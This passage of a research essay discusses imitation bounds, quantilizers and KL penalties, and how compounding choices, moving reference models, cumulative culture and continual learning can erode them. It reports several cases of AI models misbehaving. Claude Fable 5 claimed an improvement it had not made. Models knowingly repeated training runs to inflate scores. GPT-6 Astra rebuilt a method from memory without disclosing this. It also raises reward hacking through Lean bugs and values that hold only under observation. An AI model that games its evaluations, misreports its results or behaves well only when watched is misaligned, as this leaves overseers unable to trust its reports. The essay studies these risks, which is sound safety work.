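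In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for most of her career, found that it relied on a completely new kind of code. She called it "alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, and she found the paper nearly impossible to read without help from an AI. An agent held closer to the way mathematicians write might have missed the construction, but people could have learned sooner from any construction it did find.

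These results show that a system that starts by imitating humans isn't limited to human knowledge. They leave open whether it can make such discoveries while staying close to an imitator, because the models behind the proofs also had heavy reward training. It isn't publicly known how far that training moved them from models of human text.

A fixed KL budget would be hard to keep to over work this long. If a model diverged from its imitator by only 0.001 nats per line over 17.4 million lines, the total would be 17,400 nats. A budget of 20 nats, the larger one in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, would allow about a millionth of a nat per line. The true total might be much lower if most of the divergence came from a single switch to an unusually capable style of mathematics, since a model that updates on its own output soon assigns high probability to more of the same.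 But then the budget would be equally ineffective against a single switch to something harmful.

AI systems have been much less inventive in research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method or had internet access.

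GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better results by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores.

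This test doesn't isolate the effect of imitation any more than the proofs do, because these models also had heavy reward training. The better of the two results came from recombining what people had already published, which may reflect a limit of imitation, but the quality of feedback is at least as good an explanation for the difference from the proofs. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid with very little compute, while an experiment on training methods takes a lot of compute and its result is partly noise.

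If feedback is what matters, an imitation bound reduces capability most where a machine can check its own work easily and accurately, as in Go and formal mathematics. Designers also need a bound least in those areas, because the proxy reward is so close to what they want. Even there, the proxy reward isn't perfect. Aaronson notes that errors in the proof assistant Lean have previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such errors, though he sees no sign that any AI has.

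Epoch's further tests suggest that inventing the method was only part of the difficulty. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Claude Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

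## Repeated choices and a base policy that moves

An agent that writes a proof or runs a training experiment makes thousands of choices in a row. If an imitation bound applies to each choice separately, small departures from human behavior can add up to a course of action no person would take. The same can happen over several generations of models when developers measure each new model against the last one instead of against people.

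### Ten small steps

Suppose a fundraiser contacts a donor every day for ten days, and people choose a pushy message one day in ten, independently of what they did before. A person would be pushy on all ten days once in 10 billion campaigns. A quantilizer with q at one tenth that chooses a complete ten-day plan can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so it would be pushy every day at most once in a billion campaigns. If the agent instead quantilizes afresh each morning, and pushy messages raise the most money, it will be pushy every day in every campaign. Each daily choice stays within the tenfold cap, but the ten caps multiply, so the whole plan can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

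An agent that chooses daily would need a q of about 0.79 to keep the whole plan within a tenfold cap, so it would discard only the worst 21 percent of human actions. Over 1,000 choices, it would need a q of about 0.998 and would practically be an imitator.

Compounding also makes selection at every step very useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps and people get each one right nine times in ten. They complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and a quantilizer that selects from the top tenth of complete attempts succeeds at most once in 3,800. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.9 would succeed every time, provided the proxy reward reliably identifies mistakes.

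The danger depends on how the harm arises. If each pushy message does separate harm, each day's expected harm rises at most tenfold, and so does the expected total. Taylor's original work on quantilizers covered this case. But a donor who can ignore one pushy message may cut all ties after ten in a row, and then only the cap of 10 billion applies.

### Kosoy's version for sequences of choices

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to problems where each choice affects what happens next. Kosoy uses a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite number of situations, in which the agent's action determines how likely each one is to come next. Every situation has a known reward and a hidden penalty that is never negative. The designers know only that the penalty averages at most 1 when the agent follows the base policy. Kosoy looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result if an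 adversary chooses the penalties.

The adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the situation that the agent visits most disproportionately. If people spend 1 percent of their time in some situation, the penalty there can be as high as 100 without pushing their average above 1. An agent that spends 8 percent of its time there then has an average penalty of 8, which is the ratio of its time to theirs. This gives

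guaranteed value = average reward − η × largest such ratio

where η (eta) is the weight on the hidden penalty. The bound therefore applies to the situations an agent reaches, so it can catch a drift made up of normal-looking steps, like that of the insulin agent described earlier.

Kosoy's agent can't just keep the top fraction of what people do, because it can't choose its situations freely. A fundraiser, for example, can't spend every day meeting employers, because finding them takes time too. But if the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it can choose well based only on its current situation, though unlike an ordinary maximizer it may need to choose at random. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows that a computer can find the best policy exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing a sequence of choices is not fundamentally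 harder than maximizing.

The guarantee assumes that harm depends only on the current situation and adds up over time. The case of the pestered donor fits this assumption only if the description of each situation includes how many pushy messages have already gone out. Designers can include this history, but the number of situations then grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 possible histories, and 30 have more than a billion, so a method that is fast relative to the number of situations may still be far too slow. The agent must also know in advance how its environment responds to every action. Kosoy planned to remove this requirement and hoped that a base policy that rarely falls into irreversible traps could help a learning agent avoid them.

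### When the reference model moves

These guarantees also assume a fixed base policy, but developers sometimes replace it during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reasoning training run with a KL penalty. As training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated and the model changed less and less. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model they were training. Each replacement reset the divergence to zero, so the model could keep improving.

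Every replacement weakens the bound to the original model. Apart from the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1, a KL-regularized agent multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/λ). If the result becomes the new base policy, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After n complete rounds, the agent's probabilities are proportional to

base(a) × exp[n × reward(a)/λ]

This is the best policy for a single round with a penalty of λ/n, so with enough rounds the penalty practically disappears.

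The table uses the earlier example of an agent that could send the usual letter, send a better one, or exploit a flaw in the scoring with a trick that people use once in 10,000 letters. The rewards are again 1, 2 and 20, and λ is 5 in every round.

| Round | How often the agent uses the trick | Divergence from the previous round, in nats | Divergence from people, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
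| 2 | 16% | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.31 | 7.88 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.10 | 9.17 |

The four rounds' divergences add up to less than 2 nats, but the agent ends more than 9 nats from human behavior. Someone who checked only the fourth round would see little change in the model.

Moving the reference model can still improve a model's work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference model with a penalty that stays tied to the original model but weakens to λ/2 in the second round, λ/3 in the third, and so on. In theory, both methods lead to the same policy if every round runs to completion, but in practice the weakening penalty did better than a constant one, and the resets did better still. The researchers attribute this to each reset keeping the model close to a region where the reward model had proved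 good in the previous round. That is a sensible reason to stay close to a recent model, but it doesn't guarantee that the recent model still behaves like people.

A base policy can also move when a new model learns from its predecessor's outputs. Suppose developers train each model on the half of the last model's outputs with the higher proxy reward. Each generation is then a quantilizer with q at one half, so it can at most double the probability of any output. After 20 generations, an output could be up to about a million times as likely as it was under the first model. Something similar could happen without a deliberate filter, because people publish the outputs they like and later models learn from what people publish.

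Even that cap depends on each model reproducing the selected outputs exactly. A learned model may give a small probability to outputs its predecessor never produced, and the next round of selection can increase that probability.

The problem would become constant in agents that keep learning after release, which is called *continual learning*. Many current alignment techniques assume a single static base model, according to the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes. Later learning could therefore make a model forget its safety training, as it can with old skills.

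Developers could avoid this drift by always measuring divergence from one fixed, tested checkpoint. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests letting the updated agent work on a task until its total KL divergence from the checkpoint passes a threshold, and then letting the checkpoint take over. Alternatively, the updated agent could write only brief, general instructions for the checkpoint to follow. The paper leaves open whether these are the most promising methods. A threshold for each task would still let departures add up across tasks. A fixed checkpoint also goes out of date, like the copiers in Rogers' model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that lacks information about software libraries released in March.

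### Technology that nobody designed

People have gone through a similar process for much longer. They learn most of what they know from others, change a little of it, and tend to keep the versions that work. Researchers call the result *cumulative culture*. It includes tools such as bows and kayaks, which improved over many generations until they were better than anything one person could have invented alone.

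In 2019 the anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether such improvement requires people to understand what they are improving. Participants had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each person saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. Letting people pass on written theories did not noticeably change how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories covered only one of the two physical principles that mattered, and people who received such a theory tried a narrower range of designs.

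François Osiurak and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2021, when they partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding increased as the wheels improved. A wheel with four sliding weights and a clear measure of speed is also unusually easy to improve by trial and error, so the original result doesn't show that people could have developed a kayak without understanding anything about boats.

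The disagreement matters for anyone who monitors AI agents. If a technology can improve without anyone understanding it better, inspecting each agent's reasoning may reveal little about how a population of agents will change. A monitor has more to look for if understanding improves along with the technology. Either way, a series of people, each making only a few changes, produced something better than the first of them had.

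*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) simulates how copying can take a population beyond what its members could do alone. Its 100 agents learned skills in order, each skill building on the last. An agent first tried to copy the next skill from its most successful neighbor, and tried to innovate only if that neighbor had nothing more to teach. Roughly half of all possible innovations were worthless. Each agent had enough resources for 100 attempts at innovation or 200 acts of copying over its lifetime, so copiers could reach skills that no agent could reach by innovating alone.

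When every agent could copy every other agent, the average payoff rose slowly, with the logarithm of the population's size. Larger populations therefore optimized further even though every agent followed the same rule. Adding connections between agents made their skills more advanced but less varied, and the average payoff was highest with a moderate number of connections.

Such growth isn't inevitable. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, argue that earlier models produced it too easily because they assumed that cultures improve only by adding things. In their own model, a society's culture and the problems it faces both change over time. A society gains resources when its culture fits its problems, gains more when those problems are complex, and spends the resources on further change. Most simulated societies ran out of resources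 and stopped developing. Growth continued only in rare cases, when both the culture and the problems were under strong enough selection and underwent enough random change. A population of AI agents might stall in the same way if its problems never became more complex.

But where improvement continues, a bound on each agent doesn't limit what the population optimizes. Suppose a million copies of a fundraising agent each write appeals that a person might plausibly have written. Charities keep the appeals that raise the most money, and the next agents learn from those. Most of the optimization happens outside the agents, where the bound doesn't apply. After enough rounds, the appeals could be far more manipulative than anything people wrote at the start, even though no agent tried to manipulate anyone. Human cultures have some protection against this because people can also reject a practice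 they find cruel or dishonest, but a charity that selects only by money raised removes that protection.

### Byrnes on open-ended learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that selection by results will eventually replace whatever an AI system learned by imitating people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes sees only two practical explanations of how an AI could achieve something difficult. It may imitate skilled people, which Byrnes thinks is where language models get almost all their abilities, or it may search for actions that achieve its goals.

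Byrnes accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't. Systems that search for outcomes are ruthless by default because they pursue an objective by any means available, so they would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

The trouble with imitation, according to Byrnes, is that it can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Since 30,000 BC, humanity has invented science, industry and much else without any more advanced teacher. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks what would let them make comparable progress. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

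1. The models would have to store new fields of knowledge in their weights, because they can't build on a large body of unfamiliar ideas that they have only as text in front of them.
2. They would need a rule for deciding which new ideas to keep.
3. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound and the process would go off course.
4. The rule would therefore have to depend on outcomes.
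5. As the updates accumulated, the influence of the original human text would shrink, until almost everything in the models came from the rule.

Suppose, for example, that each year's updates preserved 90 percent of the remaining influence of human text. About 35 percent of the original influence would be left after ten years, and less than 0.003 percent after a century.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that continual learning requires changing weights. Suppose developers train a model with a language model's architecture to predict the moves of a game-playing program as that program improves from scratch, then freeze the model's weights. Byrnes expects the model to reproduce the kinds of play it saw, but not to keep improving over the next 10 million moves. To do that, it would have to simulate millions of changes to the program's weights while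 its own stayed fixed. Similarly, a model may be good at imitating someone before or after they spend a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how they learn it.

Several readers objected that a model can write notes and reread them, building each insight on the last. Byrnes replied that a page of notes about linear algebra is gibberish to a model that has never seen a matrix, and that adding more notes doesn't help. One reader trained a small network to imitate a standard learning rule for multi-armed bandits over 50 steps, and it continued to learn successfully up to step 100. So a frozen network can imitate some kinds of learning, but this rule only keeps a running record of payoffs and doesn't build concepts on top of other concepts. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are a more serious challenge to Byrnes's doubts about language models, though the models behind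 them had also trained heavily on outcomes, as one would expect from the rest of the argument.

### Whether human values would survive

The claim about dilution matters most for an imitation bound. If the claim is right, a system can't both keep learning without limit and stay close to the people it once imitated.

Developers might prevent dilution by continuing *character training*, which teaches a model to maintain certain values and a certain personality. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that an agent that learns on the job could receive a little of this training each day before going back to work. Keeping it at 5 percent of all updates, for example, would stop its share from shrinking toward zero. However, a constant share doesn't guarantee that the trained character will prevail over a conflicting reward. The training could also teach the model only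 to look good to its trainers, the kind of distortion Byrnes fears.

Another reply is that learners interpret new experience in light of their existing values. People choose smaller goals that fit their values, and often notice when succeeding at one conflicts with what they care about. A model could likewise check whether an update fits its character. There is some evidence that character can last. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* concedes that Claude's persona stayed somewhat similar after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One defender of this view thinks an instilled character would more likely than not survive continual learning.

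People do learn open-endedly without becoming ruthless, but Byrnes explains this differently. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes proposes that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others approve of them or when they imagine that approval. A teenager who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor feels proud immediately, long before the plan succeeds. This fits the earlier suggestion that social approval supports much of human planning.

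If Byrnes is right, learning never weakens this reward, because the brain keeps supplying it, probably thousands of times a day. Values that a model learned from text would have no such source. Byrnes expects AI systems based on reinforcement learning to lack anything similar unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models have learned some approval-seeking behavior from people, but the same essay leaves open whether that behavior would last as the models became more powerful.

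Values could also shift without any central rule for selecting ideas. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares an agent learning on the job to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time. It also reports an argument by Alex Mallen about agents that share memories. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later agents, so such values are especially likely to spread, and cumulative culture would then be changing the agents' goals.

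Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra suggests a test of whether new knowledge has to go into the weights. Researchers could train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, give it several textbooks on the subject, and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. If it succeeded, models might be able to learn new fields without changing their weights, and the argument for dilution would be much weaker.

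To test dilution, researchers could train copies of one model on outcomes for different lengths of time, with and without continuing character training. They would then put the copies in situations where bad behavior earned more reward and seemed certain to go unnoticed. Byrnes's argument implies that good behavior in these situations would keep declining with more training, even if the models still behaved well when someone was watching. If human-like values can persist, the decline should level off.

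Smaller experiments could start sooner. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes giving a model conflicting goals and observing how it resolves the conflict. It also proposes letting a model revise its own principles, training it on the reasoning behind its revisions, and repeating this to see whether the principles stabilize. The number of rounds would matter a lot, because it's hard to tell stable values from slowly eroding ones in a short experiment.
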